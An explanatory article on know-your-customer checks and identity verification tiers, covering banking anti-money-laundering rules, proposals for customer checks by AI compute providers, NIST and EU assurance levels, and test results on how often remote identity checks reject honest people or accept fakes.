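# Identity verification tiers for high-value services and computing power

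## Why services check who their customers are

Know your customer (KYC) is the duty or practice of establishing who a customer is before and while serving them. The law requires it of banks and, in many countries, of casinos, estate agents and dealers in precious metals for at least part of their business. Most of these firms sort customers or transactions into risk tiers, each with a set depth of checks. Some also run access tiers, in which customers who pass further checks get higher limits or more services. A customer might open an ordinary current account with a passport, but should expect questions about where the money came from if they want to move several million through it. Since the early 2020s, governments and technology companies have begun to apply similar checks to rented computing power and, more recently, to some AI models.

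### One customer's path through a bank

A woman in the United States might open a bank account, receive her salary in it for three years, and then wire $400,000 to buy a house.

She starts with identification, in which she states who she is and the bank records it. *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of its federal regulations), requires the bank to collect at least her name, date of birth, street address and an identification number before opening the account. For an American this is the taxpayer number, and for a foreigner it may be a passport number. The next step is verification, in which the bank checks her claim against evidence. An employee may look at an unexpired document with a photograph, such as a driving licence, or the bank may compare her details with those held by a credit bureau, a public database or another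 bank. Together the two steps make up identity proofing, which establishes that a claimed identity exists and belongs to the person claiming it. The bank needs only a "reasonable belief" that it knows who she is. Some schemes grade the strength of the proofing in assurance levels.

The bank may let her start using the account before it has verified her identity, but it must finish within a reasonable time after she opens it. The bank must decide in advance what she can do in the meantime, when it would close the account and when it would report her. It must also compare her name with federal lists of known or suspected terrorists.

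From then on, the bank authenticates her each time she logs in, using a password, a fingerprint or a code on her phone to confirm that the user is the person whose identity it checked earlier. Authentication doesn't tell the bank anything more about who she is. If a thief had opened the account with a stolen passport, even flawless authentication would let the thief back in every time.

The bank monitors her account for as long as she is a customer. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, expects banks to understand what an account is for and to compare transactions with what they know of the customer (FATF 2012, *The FATF Recommendations*, February 2025 edition). Where necessary, banks should also ask about the source of funds, meaning where the money in a particular transaction came from. Her account, which has held only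 a monthly salary, suddenly receives $400,000 and sends it on two days later. That looks odd, but it is also what happens when someone moves house. The bank may ask for the contract on the flat she sold. If the papers match, it lets the transfer go through, with information on the sender and recipient that must stay with the payment through every bank that handles it.

Her transfer may never lead to a report. US banks report in two situations. First, they must report cash transactions over $10,000, suspicious or not, according to *History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws* by FinCEN (the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the Treasury bureau that administers these laws). A wire is not cash, so it doesn't trigger this report. If she had brought cash instead, the bank would have had to verify and record her name and address before concluding the transaction, under the eCFR's *Identification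 required*. The second situation depends on the bank's judgement. A bank that suspects that money comes from crime or is going to terrorists must promptly tell its country's financial intelligence unit, the agency that receives such reports. Under the FATF standards, the law should protect employees who report in good faith and forbid them to tell the customer.

Customer due diligence is the full set of checks on a customer's identity, ownership and purpose, along with continuing monitoring. Ownership hardly matters when the customer is a salaried individual, but for a company the bank has to look for the beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls it. If the bank cannot complete the checks, FATF says it should refuse the account or end the relationship, and consider filing a suspicion report. Even when a customer passes the checks, the bank keeps their identifying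 details for five years after the account closes.

### Where the duty came from

Money laundering makes criminal proceeds look legitimate. FinCEN describes three steps: criminals secretly put the money into the financial system, move it around to make it hard to trace, and bring it back as apparently clean wealth. US lawmakers placed the first duties on banks, where the money enters the system. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to report large cash transactions, identify the people who made them and keep records.

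Regulators did not enforce the reporting duty between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied, according to Egan and Heim (2023), whose *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* draws lessons for computing from banking. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, and customers became more evasive. Many began structuring, which means splitting activity into smaller parts to stay below a threshold, here $10,000. Egan and Heim say the PATRIOT Act of 2001 made structuring a crime. FinCEN, which administers these laws and is the better authority on the date, places the ban in the 1986 law that also made money laundering a federal offence.

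US banks had been reporting large cash deposits for three decades before they had to run a written identification programme for each new account. In FinCEN's timeline, suspicious activity reports start in 1992, and formal identification programmes became compulsory for most financial institutions in 2003, after the attacks of September 2001 and the PATRIOT Act. A 2016 rule added an explicit duty to identify and verify the beneficial owners of corporate customers, and firms had to comply by May 2018.

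The international standards widened in a similar way. The Group of Seven large industrial democracies set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989, and its first Forty Recommendations, in 1990, dealt with drug money. A 1996 revision extended them well beyond drugs. FATF added the financing of terrorism in October 2001 and the financing of weapons of mass destruction in 2008. Over 180 countries have endorsed the recommendations, which now cover banks, casinos, and certain kinds of work by estate agents, lawyers and accountants. FATF cannot legislate, so countries write the recommendations into their own law and are evaluated on how well they apply them. If FATF names a country as high-risk, banks elsewhere are supposed to check customers from there more closely.

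These checks cost financial firms worldwide an estimated $274 billion in 2022, according to a figure cited by Egan and Heim. The estimate comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services, so it may well be too high. FATF tries to limit the burden through the risk-based approach, the principle that checks should be proportionate to the risk. A bank must carry out every part of customer due diligence for every customer, but it decides how thorough each part should be, from simplified to enhanced, based on the risk that the customer, product or country presents. In February 2025 FATF (2025) revised the principle to put more weight on proportionality and simplified measures, noting that about 1.4 billion people still have no bank account. Heavy checks do the most harm to people with few identity documents, many of whom pose little risk.

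A $10,000 threshold is easy to apply, but customers can easily stay under it. A judgement about risk is harder to game, but two banks may reach different views of the same person. The supervisor (the public authority that oversees the service) then has to work out whether both views were reasonable.

### Chips by the hour

The other service rents out computers. AI systems run on AI accelerators, specialised chips that perform enormous numbers of simple multiplications and additions in parallel. Several accelerators sit in one computer, many linked computers form a cluster, and a data centre houses clusters and supplies them with power and cooling. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes data centres for advanced AI with tens of thousands of accelerators. Few firms can afford to build one, so many rent from a compute provider, a company that sells access to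 computing power ("compute" for short), usually through the cloud. The customer orders a number and type of machines, operates them remotely and pays by the hour.

Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, estimate that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold about two-thirds of the $180 billion market for rented servers, storage and similar infrastructure. Some AI companies run their own data centres, however, so no outside provider controls their access to the machines. Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to these companies, so that they could not avoid them by calling the use internal.

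Customers use accelerators for training and inference. To train a model, software processes a very large body of data and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question, and it continues for as long as people use the model. Egan and Heim caution that both can demand intensive computing, so a large order of chips is not enough by itself to show which one the customer plans to do.

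A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. A chip that performs 10^15 (a million billion) operations a second performs 3.6 × 10^18 in an hour. A customer who rents 10,000 such chips for 100 days pays for 24 million chip-hours and can perform at most about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Reaching the same total with 1,000 chips would take 1,000 days. Real jobs fall short of the maximum because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. The maximum is still informative because, as Heim and colleagues point out, the total a customer consumes is an upper bound on any single job within it, even if the provider does not know what the jobs were.

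Export officials need to rate a chip before anyone has used it, so the United States uses total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. The chip in the example performs 1,000 trillion operations a second, so its TPP is 16,000 if the numbers are 16 bits long. If it could handle 8-bit numbers twice as fast, its TPP would still be 16,000, so a manufacturer cannot change the rating merely by quoting the speed for shorter numbers. TPP is a property of the hardware, whereas a count of FLOP also depends on how many chips a customer had and for how long.

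### Deterring, refusing, tracing

A service may check its customers to deter misuse, to refuse people it should not serve, or to trace misuse afterwards, and often for all three reasons. When the White House ordered in January 2021 that US cloud companies verify foreign account holders, it cited both deterrence and help to investigators. Foreign hackers were renting American servers, then moving to new ones and destroying the evidence before investigators could obtain records through the courts.

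An identity check can work well for one purpose, such as refusing, tracing or deterring criminals, and badly for another. If a fraudster with no record opens a bank account under his real name, screening him against lists won't lead the bank to refuse him, but the police will have his name and address within a day of the fraud. A hacker in a country that won't extradite him may also give his real name, because being traced does him little harm, so the check doesn't deter him. Someone who uses another person's documents avoids both refusal and tracing, because the records lead to the victim of the theft, though the trouble of obtaining the documents may deter a casual offender.

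US rules allow a bank to verify a customer after opening the account. This does little harm to a later investigation, because the record will exist by then, but it works poorly for refusing a customer who needs the account for only a few days. Banks are not allowed to tell customers about suspicion reports, so the reports can help investigators but, unlike a public warning, cannot deter the people they concern.

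Heim and colleagues distinguish between record keeping, verification and enforcement by compute providers. Records let investigators link an incident to a customer. In verification, the provider actively checks customers' identities and activities, and in enforcement it cuts a customer off. A provider could keep good records without ever attempting verification or enforcement.

### Why computing came to resemble banking

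Allison and Triolo trace the American interest in cloud customers to three worries that merged: hackers were working from rented servers, Chinese firms that could not buy advanced American chips could still rent them, and officials feared what the most powerful AI models might make possible. Compute providers looked like a convenient place to act on all three because, like banks, they stand between the state and a large number of customers and already keep billing records. There are also far fewer providers able to supply the largest training runs than there are banks. Microsoft's Brad Smith called for checks modelled on KYC, and Egan and Heim developed the idea into a proposal in 2023. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents customer checks on compute as "a natural extension of its success in finance". That overstates the record in finance, where the system went unenforced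 for over a decade and the people it targeted learned to split their deposits. But the argument based on the providers' position does not depend on that success.

A bank sees a payment's amount, sender and recipient, and can ask whether the payment makes sense. A compute provider sees how many chips a customer rents, how they are connected, how long they run and perhaps how much power they draw. It normally cannot inspect the customer's code or data, and some providers sell "confidential computing" designed to make such inspection technically impossible. A payment also passes to another institution, which may check it again, whereas a training run ends in a file that the customer can take away. But a compute provider can shut off access at any moment, unlike a chip exporter, which cannot recall a chip it has shipped.

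Heim and colleagues also found that customers can falsify much of the identifying information that providers collect, such as names, billing addresses and the internet addresses they connect from, but can hardly alter the record of hours and machines used for billing. A provider may therefore know precisely how much computing a customer used but be wrong about who the customer is. For the few customers who rent at the largest scale, the researchers suggest adopting the most intensive checks used in finance, up to commissioning intelligence reports on the company's owners.

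## How strongly an identity has been verified

A service's chance of misidentifying a customer depends on how it checked their identity. In *Digital Identity Guidelines*, Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues (2025) define identity proofing as "establishing a relationship between a subject accessing online services and a real-life person", and they allow confidence in that relationship to vary. They wrote the guidelines for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that sets technical standards for federal bodies. Private firms may choose to follow them.

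Proofing can go wrong in two ways. The applicant may have invented the identity or may be claiming somebody else's.

### What proofing does not establish

Identity proofing indicates little about how secure later logins are. NIST (2025) grades proofing and authentication separately, so a service can combine a strong login with no proofing. An online forum might require a security key without ever asking for the user's name. Temoshok and colleagues allow such pseudonymous accounts, as long as the provider records that it has not proofed the holder.

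A service can sometimes estimate a person's age without knowing who they are, using software that guesses age from a photograph. *Position: Age Estimation Models Do Not Process Biometric Data* (2026) argues that software which performs near chance at telling people apart cannot identify them. Age checks get confused with identity checks because many services ask for a passport, and so collect a full identity to learn whether someone is over 18.

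Proofing also does not show what a customer intends. The guidelines by Temoshok and colleagues do not cover whether someone is suitable for a service or entitled to it.

### A remote check, step by step

Most people now go through identity proofing on a phone. Someone applying for an account from home might complete five steps in a few minutes without speaking to anyone.

1. **Document capture.** He photographs his driving licence inside the service's app. The app should take the picture live and look for signs that a physical card is in front of the camera, so that he cannot simply submit an edited image file.

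2. **Validation.** Software inspects the card's security features and compares the data in its barcode with the printed text. The service then checks his name, date of birth and licence number against an authoritative or credible source, such as the records of the agency that issued the card. Temoshok and colleagues allow the document software to accept at most 10% of fraudulent documents and to reject at most 10% of genuine ones. These limits don't apply to a passport with a chip, because the service can check the issuing government's digital signature on the data instead of judging a picture.

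3. **Selfie match.** He photographs his face, and software scores its similarity to the portrait on the card. The service sets a threshold that the score must reach. A higher threshold means fewer false acceptances, in which an impostor passes, and more false rejections, in which the real owner fails. The NIST limits are one false acceptance in 10,000 comparisons with an impostor and one false rejection in 100 comparisons with the owner. According to *Position*, the EU's border entry system must meet the same limit on false rejections but may accept one impostor in 2,000.

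4. **Liveness test.** The software also has to establish that the face belongs to a live person in front of the camera and not to a photograph, a mask or a screen. An active test asks him to do something, such as turn his head, and a passive test only analyses the images. NIST requires that fewer than 7% of impostor attempts get through. Some attackers bypass the camera and feed in a forged video, which may be a deepfake, meaning media that AI has generated or altered to imitate a person. Temoshok and colleagues require services to look for this, to test their detection software and to disclose how often it misses forgeries, but they set no maximum.

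5. **Binding.** The service ties the account to something he will use to log in, such as his phone. It also sends a notice to an address it has validated, so that if he is an impostor the real owner of the identity has a chance to hear of it. If he sets up his login later, in a separate session, the service has to confirm that the same person has come back, by means of a code or a new comparison of his face.

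If the document check and the selfie match only just meet their error limits and make their errors independently, 0.90 × 0.99, or about 89%, of genuine applicants pass both. The other 11% or so fail, not counting any errors in the liveness test.

The steps do not add up in the same way against impostors, because only some of them can catch each kind of fraud. Someone who uses a forged card with his own photograph matches the photograph and is a live person, so only the validation step can stop him. A stolen genuine card passes validation, which leaves only the face checks to stop the person using it. A selfie matcher that errs once in 10,000 times does not help against the forged card, and the standard allows the document software to miss one forgery in ten. The database lookup helps if the details on the card are invented, but less if they belong to a real person.

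### American and European assurance levels

NIST grades identity proofing in three assurance levels, and the EU grades electronic identities as low, substantial or high. The NIST levels depend on the quality of the evidence. Fair evidence comes from an issuer that followed formal procedures to confirm the holder's identity, such as a phone company or a bank subject to customer identification rules. Strong evidence, such as a driving licence, also carries a portrait or other biometric and comes from an issuer under public or regulatory oversight. Superior evidence, such as a passport with a chip, adds digitally signed data, and its issuer must have seen the holder in an attended session.

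| Level | What the applicant must show | What the level aims to do |
|---|---|---|
| NIST level 1 | One piece of evidence, fair or better, with the details checked against records and some proof that it is the applicant's | Limit automated mass enrolment, invented identities and the use of leaked personal data |
| NIST level 2 | One fair and one strong piece, two strong pieces, or one superior piece, with stricter proof of ownership | Also limit targeted attacks, basic forgery, stolen documents and simple deception |
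| NIST level 3 | The same evidence, in a session with a trained agent at a site the provider controls, plus a face, fingerprint or other biometric that the provider keeps | Also limit advanced forgery and later denials by the account holder |
| EU low | Evidence that the authorities can assume to be genuine and to be the applicant's, for an identity known to exist | Reduce the risk of misuse |
| EU substantial | Possession of evidence that someone has checked, with steps against lost, stolen or expired documents | Reduce the risk substantially |
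| EU high | Usually photographic or biometric evidence that is valid according to an authoritative source, and a comparison of the person's physical characteristics with that source | Prevent misuse |

NIST's first level does not require a face comparison. An applicant can instead return a code sent to a phone number or postal address associated with their identity evidence. The second level offers three routes. Two are an automated biometric comparison and a login to an existing digital account or credential. In the third, which uses no automated biometrics, a person compares the faces or the service posts a code to the applicant's home. Temoshok and colleagues say that posting a code makes mass fraud slow and expensive, but that relatives and close associates can intercept it. Customers at the same level may therefore have passed quite different checks, so the provider must record each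 customer's route and make that information available to the services relying on it.

An error in one identity check can also carry over into another. A US bank needs only a reasonable belief that it knows its customer, yet an account at that bank can count as fair evidence when the customer proves her identity elsewhere. A fraudster who passes the bank's check can then use the account as evidence with another service.

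*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1502* (2015) sets out the technical requirements for the European levels. Each level covers both the original proofing and the later login, with at least one login factor at the low level and two of different kinds at the substantial level. NIST grades proofing and login separately, so a service can require strong proofing without a particularly strong login, or the other way round. At the top level, the European rules rely on comparing the applicant's physical characteristics with an authoritative source, whereas NIST requires a supervised session at a controlled site, though the agent may appear by video at a kiosk.

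A provider may raise a customer's verification level later. The customer logs in with the strongest method on the account and supplies the missing evidence, ideally without repeating the earlier checks.

### How often honest people fail

Two US agencies have tested how products perform in practice. The General Services Administration, which buys technology and services for the federal government, examined the whole remote process. *A large-scale study of performance and equity* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports on 3,991 people who used their own phones between August 2023 and April 2024. They photographed an identity card and took a selfie for five unnamed commercial products in random order. Participants were not told whether they had passed, and the researchers reviewed the attempts by hand to keep fraud out of the results.

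The best product rejected 10.5% of these genuine people. Three others rejected between 14% and 16%, and the fifth rejected 53.1%. A rejection could come from a poor photograph, the document check, the selfie match or the liveness test, and the study does not separate these causes. The true rates may be higher, because the results leave out people who abandoned the study, and they may well have been less comfortable with the technology. Fatima and colleagues argue that an error rate above 10% has to be weighed against the alternatives, since going to an office is less convenient and checks based only on a name, birth date and social security number are easier to defraud.

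They also compared rejection rates by age, gender, ethnicity and skin tone. For each product they calculated the overall rejection rate and a margin for chance, and counted a result as inequitable if a group fell outside that margin. One product with an overall rate of 15.8% rejected Black participants, and participants with the darkest skin tones, more often than its margin allowed. Another rejected an unusually low share of Asian American and Pacific Islander participants. The best product showed no difference beyond its margin.

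That last result is weaker than it sounds. The best product had an average rejection rate of 10.5% and a margin of 4.5 percentage points, so it would still have counted as equitable if it had rejected 15% of a group, more than 40% above the average. NIST uses a stricter test for the biometric part of the process, in which no group's error rate may be more than 25% worse than the whole population's. Here that would allow a rate of about 13.1%. The margins were wide partly because some groups were small. The group with the darkest skin had only 576 participants, and three more products came close to the upper limit for that group without crossing it.

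People whom the software rejects need another way to verify their identity. Temoshok and colleagues recommend trusted referees, trained staff who can weigh unusual evidence for someone who is homeless, has a disability, has recently changed their name or lacks the standard documents. They also recommend against telling a rejected applicant exactly which detail failed, because an impostor could use the answer to correct a false claim. This also keeps honest applicants from learning what to fix.

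### How often fakes pass

Fatima and colleagues did not measure how many impostors got through. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) measured this in its Remote Identity Validation Rally, which tested the steps of the process separately at a facility in Maryland. Companies took part under code names, and some later identified themselves.

Document checking produced the worst results, according to the trade publication Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. Seven products had to tell genuine identity documents from fakes supplied through a DHS investigations laboratory. Five accepted too many fakes to meet the department's threshold, four rejected too many genuine documents, and only one met both thresholds. One product rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of the fakes, more than the 10% that NIST allows.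 Another rejected over 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of the fakes. A fake was therefore at least three times as likely as a genuine document to pass, so a pass was evidence of fraud.

The sample behind these figures is unclear. Biometric Update mentions documents from Maryland and California, while Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026), a webinar notice from a company that claims success in the test, describes more than 2,000 documents from 24 states. Either way, the gap between the best product and the rest is so large that knowing a service checks documents is not enough to judge its security.

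Selfie matching went much better. According to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*, DHS tested 16 products with 1,632 volunteers. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten met all of DHS's thresholds and five met its stricter goals, but three rejected more than half of the genuine pairs. Part of the trouble was that several products failed to find and crop the portrait on the card properly. An earlier DHS series, covered in Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance*, found products struggling with rotated portraits.

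The more serious weakness was in detecting impostors who resembled the card's owner, as someone using a brother's or cousin's licence almost always does. Tests often compare people at random, so many of the impostors differ from the owner in age or sex and are easy to catch. When DHS used demographically similar impostors, the median product's false acceptance rate rose elevenfold, and only seven of the 16 products kept the rate acceptable. The vendor Shufti, whose product was among the best five, reports 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons. That is one in 5,000, twice the rate NIST permits, although the product stayed within the limit against ordinary impostors.

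Human reviewers do not necessarily catch the false matches that face-matching algorithms make. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) finds that people's success at spotting them depends on the algorithm and on how strictly the operator has set it. This may be because the false matches that pass a strict threshold are pairs of people who look very much alike. NIST requires staff who compare faces to be assessed every year, and wants their training to include relatives and twins.

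Liveness tests did better than document checks and far worse than face matching, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. DHS tested six active and 12 passive products. The vendor Identy.io says its active product let through none of the attacks, as Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports. That result covers only the attacks the testers used, and an attacker can use others. Conditions also vary at home in ways they don't in a laboratory, so *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (2026) tested commercial products in low light and with automatic selfie capture as well as in standard conditions.

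There is less data on AI-made forgeries. Biometric Update reports the DHS results as one false acceptance rate per document product, without separating AI-made fakes from the rest, so they cannot show whether AI has made it easier to get forgeries past the software. Testing is hard partly because genuine identity documents are private and researchers cannot freely share them. *IDSPACE* (2026) offers a generator of artificial identity documents for evaluating verification systems, following earlier public collections of sample documents. Temoshok and colleagues say only that live capture and liveness tests make attacks with forged faces and video harder, and that these measures are not sufficient in all cases. They regard every form of remote proofing as vulnerable to some degree, including a live video call with a trained agent.

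These rates measure the share of fakes or of genuine applicants that a product gets wrong. The share of accepted customers who are impostors also depends on how many impostors apply.

### Keeping the documents, or not asking for them

Verifying people's identities creates records worth stealing. The news site 404 Media reported in June 2024 that an administrator's login details at AU10TIX, an Israeli company that verifies identities for large online platforms, had been available online for more than a year and gave access to images of people's identity documents. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at a customer-service contractor might have exposed photographs of identity documents from about 70,000 users. Many had sent them in to dispute a decision about their age, so the contractor had copies of their documents even though Discord only needed to know whether they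 were old enough.

A customer can quickly change a leaked password but not their face, and replacing a passport takes time and money. Leaked images also give impostors better material for later remote checks. Deleting data quickly reduces these risks, and the General Services Administration required the companies in its study to erase all data within 24 hours of each transaction. But a service that wants to trace misuse months later needs to keep some data, as US banks must. NIST's third level requires the provider to keep a biometric sample, which helps prove later who opened the account but makes a breach of that provider worse.

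Selective disclosure limits the data a service receives by letting a person prove one attribute, such as being over 18, without revealing the others. In a common design, the issuer, such as a licensing agency, attaches a random number to each fact about the holder and runs each pair through a hash function, a calculation that turns data into a short code and cannot practically be reversed. The agency signs the list of codes and sends it to the holder's phone with the facts and the random numbers. When a shop asks for proof of age, the phone sends the signed list, the fact "over 18" and its random number. The shop repeats the calculation, finds the result on the list and checks the agency's signature. The phone also signs a fresh challenge with a key that stays on the device, to show that the data wasn't copied from another phone.

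The random numbers matter because many facts are easy to guess. A century has only about 36,500 possible birth dates, and without the added number a shop could run all of them through the function and see which one matched. The signed list also looks the same wherever the holder shows it, so two shops could compare their copies and learn that they had dealt with the same person. Issuers can prevent this by supplying a batch of lists, each for one use.

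An EU regulation adopted in 2024 requires each member state to offer at least one digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet is an app that holds official credentials and lets its owner choose which attributes to share. It must meet the high assurance level, and citizens can choose whether to use it. Banks and some other private services that must use strong customer authentication will have to accept the wallets about a year after that deadline.

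A bank has to screen its customers' names against a sanctions list, so a digital identity wallet can't hide them from the bank. The wallet is still better than a photographed passport. The bank receives signed data, which is much harder to forge than a picture, and a thief who breaks into the bank's files finds a name and a birth date instead of a reusable image. But the wallet carries over any mistake in the original identity check, so if an official issues one to an impostor, every service that trusts it will accept him.

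### The customer who sells the account

Suppose a man passes every step honestly. The licence is his, his face matches and he is plainly alive. A week later he sells the account and gives the buyer his phone and code. This is not a false acceptance, and a better document checker or a supervised session would have reached the same result. Verification at NIST level 3 would have established his identity with great confidence, but he no longer uses the account.

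Safeguards against identity theft rely on the victim objecting. A notice of enrolment warns people when a stranger has used their identity, and NIST has agents look for signs that a third party is coaching or coercing the applicant. A person who willingly sells their identity ignores the notice and has no reason to look distressed. Stronger authentication, including the hardware keys that some AI companies require, ties the login to an object, which the seller can also hand over.

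A service could compare the user's face with the face it originally verified, either at intervals or before any unusually risky action. This catches a buyer who is alone with the phone. It is less effective when the seller stays in touch and will look into the camera when asked, though each check still adds trouble and exposes the seller. Within one service, searching all accounts for the same face can also stop one person from opening 50 to sell, though not many people from selling one account each. NIST permits such searches, with no more than one false hit in 1,000, and requires a human review before the service turns anyone away. At that rate, a million honest applicants could lead to up to 1,000 reviews.

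A sold account still carries the seller's name, so an investigator who traces fraud to it can find the seller. That risk may deter people with a job and a fixed address more than people who badly need the money. Misuse of business accounts is even harder to detect because sharing them is normal. One employee passes the check and opens the account, and colleagues whose identities the service has never verified use it every day, so a new user doesn't indicate a problem.

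## Matching the depth of checks to the risk

A bank that knows exactly who a customer is still has to decide how closely to watch him. A government minister might open an account with a chipped passport in a supervised session and still need more scrutiny than almost any other customer, because he awards public contracts and could take bribes. A street vendor with no identity document may be able to offer only a photograph and a thumbprint. If her account can hold no more than a few hundred dollars, the bank can open it with few questions, because a money launderer would gain little from it.

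The minister has a high assurance level because the bank has verified his identity thoroughly, but he is in a high risk tier, so he gets deeper checks. The vendor has a low assurance level and a low access tier, which limits what she can do with the account. Her low risk depends on that limit. If the bank lifted it without learning more about her, her account would become one of its riskier ones. Banks usually advertise access tiers, because they want customers to qualify for them, and keep risk tiers private.

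### Simplified, standard and enhanced checks

Standard due diligence consists of checks on identity, ownership and purpose, with continuing monitoring. Simplified due diligence has the same parts but less of each. The FATF standards suggest, for example, that a bank might verify identity only once the account passes a certain value, update its records less often, or infer the purpose from the type of account. A bank cannot use simplified checks if it suspects a crime. Enhanced due diligence adds closer monitoring, a manager's approval, and questions about the customer's money and reasons.

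The size of a transaction is the simplest trigger for identity checks. The EU's new thresholds are in Regulation (EU) 2024/1624, which will apply from July 2027 to banks, crypto firms, estate agents and the other businesses it calls obliged entities. According to Springlex's online copy of *Article 19 Application of customer due diligence measures* (2024), a firm must carry out due diligence when it starts a business relationship, whatever the sum, and when it handles an occasional transaction of €10,000 or more. This threshold falls to €3,000 if the customer pays in cash and to €1,000 if the firm deals in crypto-assets, according to the European Parliament's summary. The checks apply at any value if the firm suspects money laundering, doubts the identity data it already holds, or doubts that the person it is dealing with is the customer.

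The checks a firm owes therefore depend heavily on what counts as a business relationship. The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) proposed criteria in February 2026, and Springlex's *RTS on criteria for business relationships and occasional transactions* (2026) reproduces the draft. A single donation through a crowdfunding site is an occasional transaction. Registering for an online service normally points to a relationship, because it implies that the customer will come back. Online crypto exchanges and gambling sites will thus owe full checks on most customers from the first euro, regardless of the €1,000 and €10,000 thresholds. Under the draft, firms that provide services around a transaction would count the value of the transaction and ignore their fee, so an estate agent who earns €6,000 on a €300,000 house would be well over the threshold.

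The EU regulation (on EUR-Lex) requires enhanced checks on politically exposed persons, meaning people who hold prominent public functions, regardless of the amount. Firms must get senior management approval before dealing with them, establish the source of their wealth and of the funds involved, and monitor the relationship more closely. The same measures apply to their family members and known close associates. After someone leaves office, the firm must keep some enhanced measures in place for at least 12 months, and for longer if the risk remains. Each member state must publish a list of the exact functions that count, so firms don't have to decide this themselves. For a country's own politicians, FATF asks for the extra measures only if the relationship is otherwise high-risk.

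The depth of checks also depends on whether the customer's country is on FATF's list of high-risk countries. The EU regulation requires enhanced checks for people applying for residence rights in return for an investment and for some very wealthy clients. Springlex (2024) sets out the regulation's additional measures for higher-risk relationships in which a firm handles at least €5 million through personalised services.

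Unlike these triggers, unusual behaviour can arise at any time and often concerns a single payment. The house buyer's $400,000 transfer did not make her a high-risk customer, so a bank that moved her permanently into a higher tier would waste staff time on her.

### Permission to check less

Firms have more reason to add checks than to remove them, because supervisors can fine them for missing a money launderer but hardly anyone penalises them for asking customers for unnecessary documents. FATF's February 2025 changes to its standards address this imbalance. Countries must now "allow and encourage" simplified measures where the risk is lower, whereas many had only tolerated them. Supervisors must consider what a firm has already done to reduce a risk, so that an incomplete understanding does not lead them to push it into excessive checks. FATF also replaced "commensurate" with "proportionate",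 which it defined as matching the level of risk and effectively reducing it.

The standards used to list remote business, where the firm never meets the customer, as an example of potentially higher risk. Another amendment now limits this to firms that have not taken suitable precautions. The change makes sense for a firm with a good remote check, but not for one whose document scanner is as weak as most of those in the US government's tests.

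FATF followed with detailed guidance in June 2025. In *Revised FATF Guidance on Inclusion Finalized*, CGAP, a research partnership on access to finance housed at the World Bank, welcomes the guidance for treating financial inclusion and the fight against crime as complementary. People without accounts use cash and informal lenders, which no bank monitors, so opening accounts for them with light checks may give investigators more information. *FATF's Revised Inclusion Guidance*, also from CGAP, is more critical. It objects that some FATF rules still apply to everyone regardless of risk. A proposal then under discussion would have required payments to carry the sender's or recipient's town and date of birth, which some people cannot readily supply. CGAP also wants clearer guidance on how supervisors should review what firms have done to reduce risk.

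The EU is having a similar debate over how much detail to collect. AMLA's *Consultation Paper on Draft RTS under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026) sets out what information firms should collect for simplified, standard and enhanced checks, to harmonise practice across the Union. EBF (2026), the European Banking Federation's response, asks for more flexibility. The banks do not want to re-verify customers whose identity they have already properly established, and want a pragmatic approach to place of birth and multiple nationalities. They have an interest in lower costs, but their complaint has some merit. A second nationality may matter for sanctions screening, yet collecting it for millions of existing customers takes staff away from the few who pose a real risk.

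The regulation lets a firm rely on the identity, ownership and purpose checks of another regulated firm, which must hand over the evidence within five working days of a request. The relying firm avoids repeating the checks but remains responsible if they turn out to be wrong.

### Accounts whose limits rise with the documents

Several countries have written the bargain offered to the street vendor into law. The table gives the rules as of the year shown; some caps have changed since.

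| Scheme | What the customer provides | Caps |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, tier 1 (2013) | Photograph and basic personal details, which the bank need not verify | ₦20,000 per deposit; ₦200,000 balance |
| Nigeria, tier 2 (2013) | The same details, verified | ₦50,000 per deposit; ₦400,000 balance |
| Nigeria, tier 3 (2013) | Full identity documents and checks | No balance cap |
| Mexico, level 1 (2011) | No identification | Deposits of 750 UDI a month |
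| Mexico, level 2 (2011) | Basic personal details | Deposits of 3,000 UDI a month |
| Mexico, level 3 (2011) | Fuller details | Deposits of 10,000 UDI a month |
| Mexico, level 4 (2011) | Full file with copies of documents | None |
| India, small account | Photograph, and a signature or thumbprint given before a bank officer | 100,000 rupees paid in per year; 10,000 withdrawn or transferred per month; 50,000 balance |
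| M-Pesa mobile money, Kenya (2023) | National identity document | 250,000 shillings per transaction; 500,000 balance |
| Binance crypto exchange (before mid-2021) | Email address | Withdrawals of 2 bitcoin a day |

The UDI is a Mexican accounting unit that rises with inflation. It was worth a little over 8 pesos in 2025, so the lowest Mexican cap was roughly 6,000 pesos a month. Nigeria fixed its caps in naira. A balance of ₦200,000 was worth about $1,300 in 2013 but would have been worth little more than $130 at 2025 exchange rates. Fixed caps restrict the poorest customers more as prices rise, unless the regulator raises the caps.

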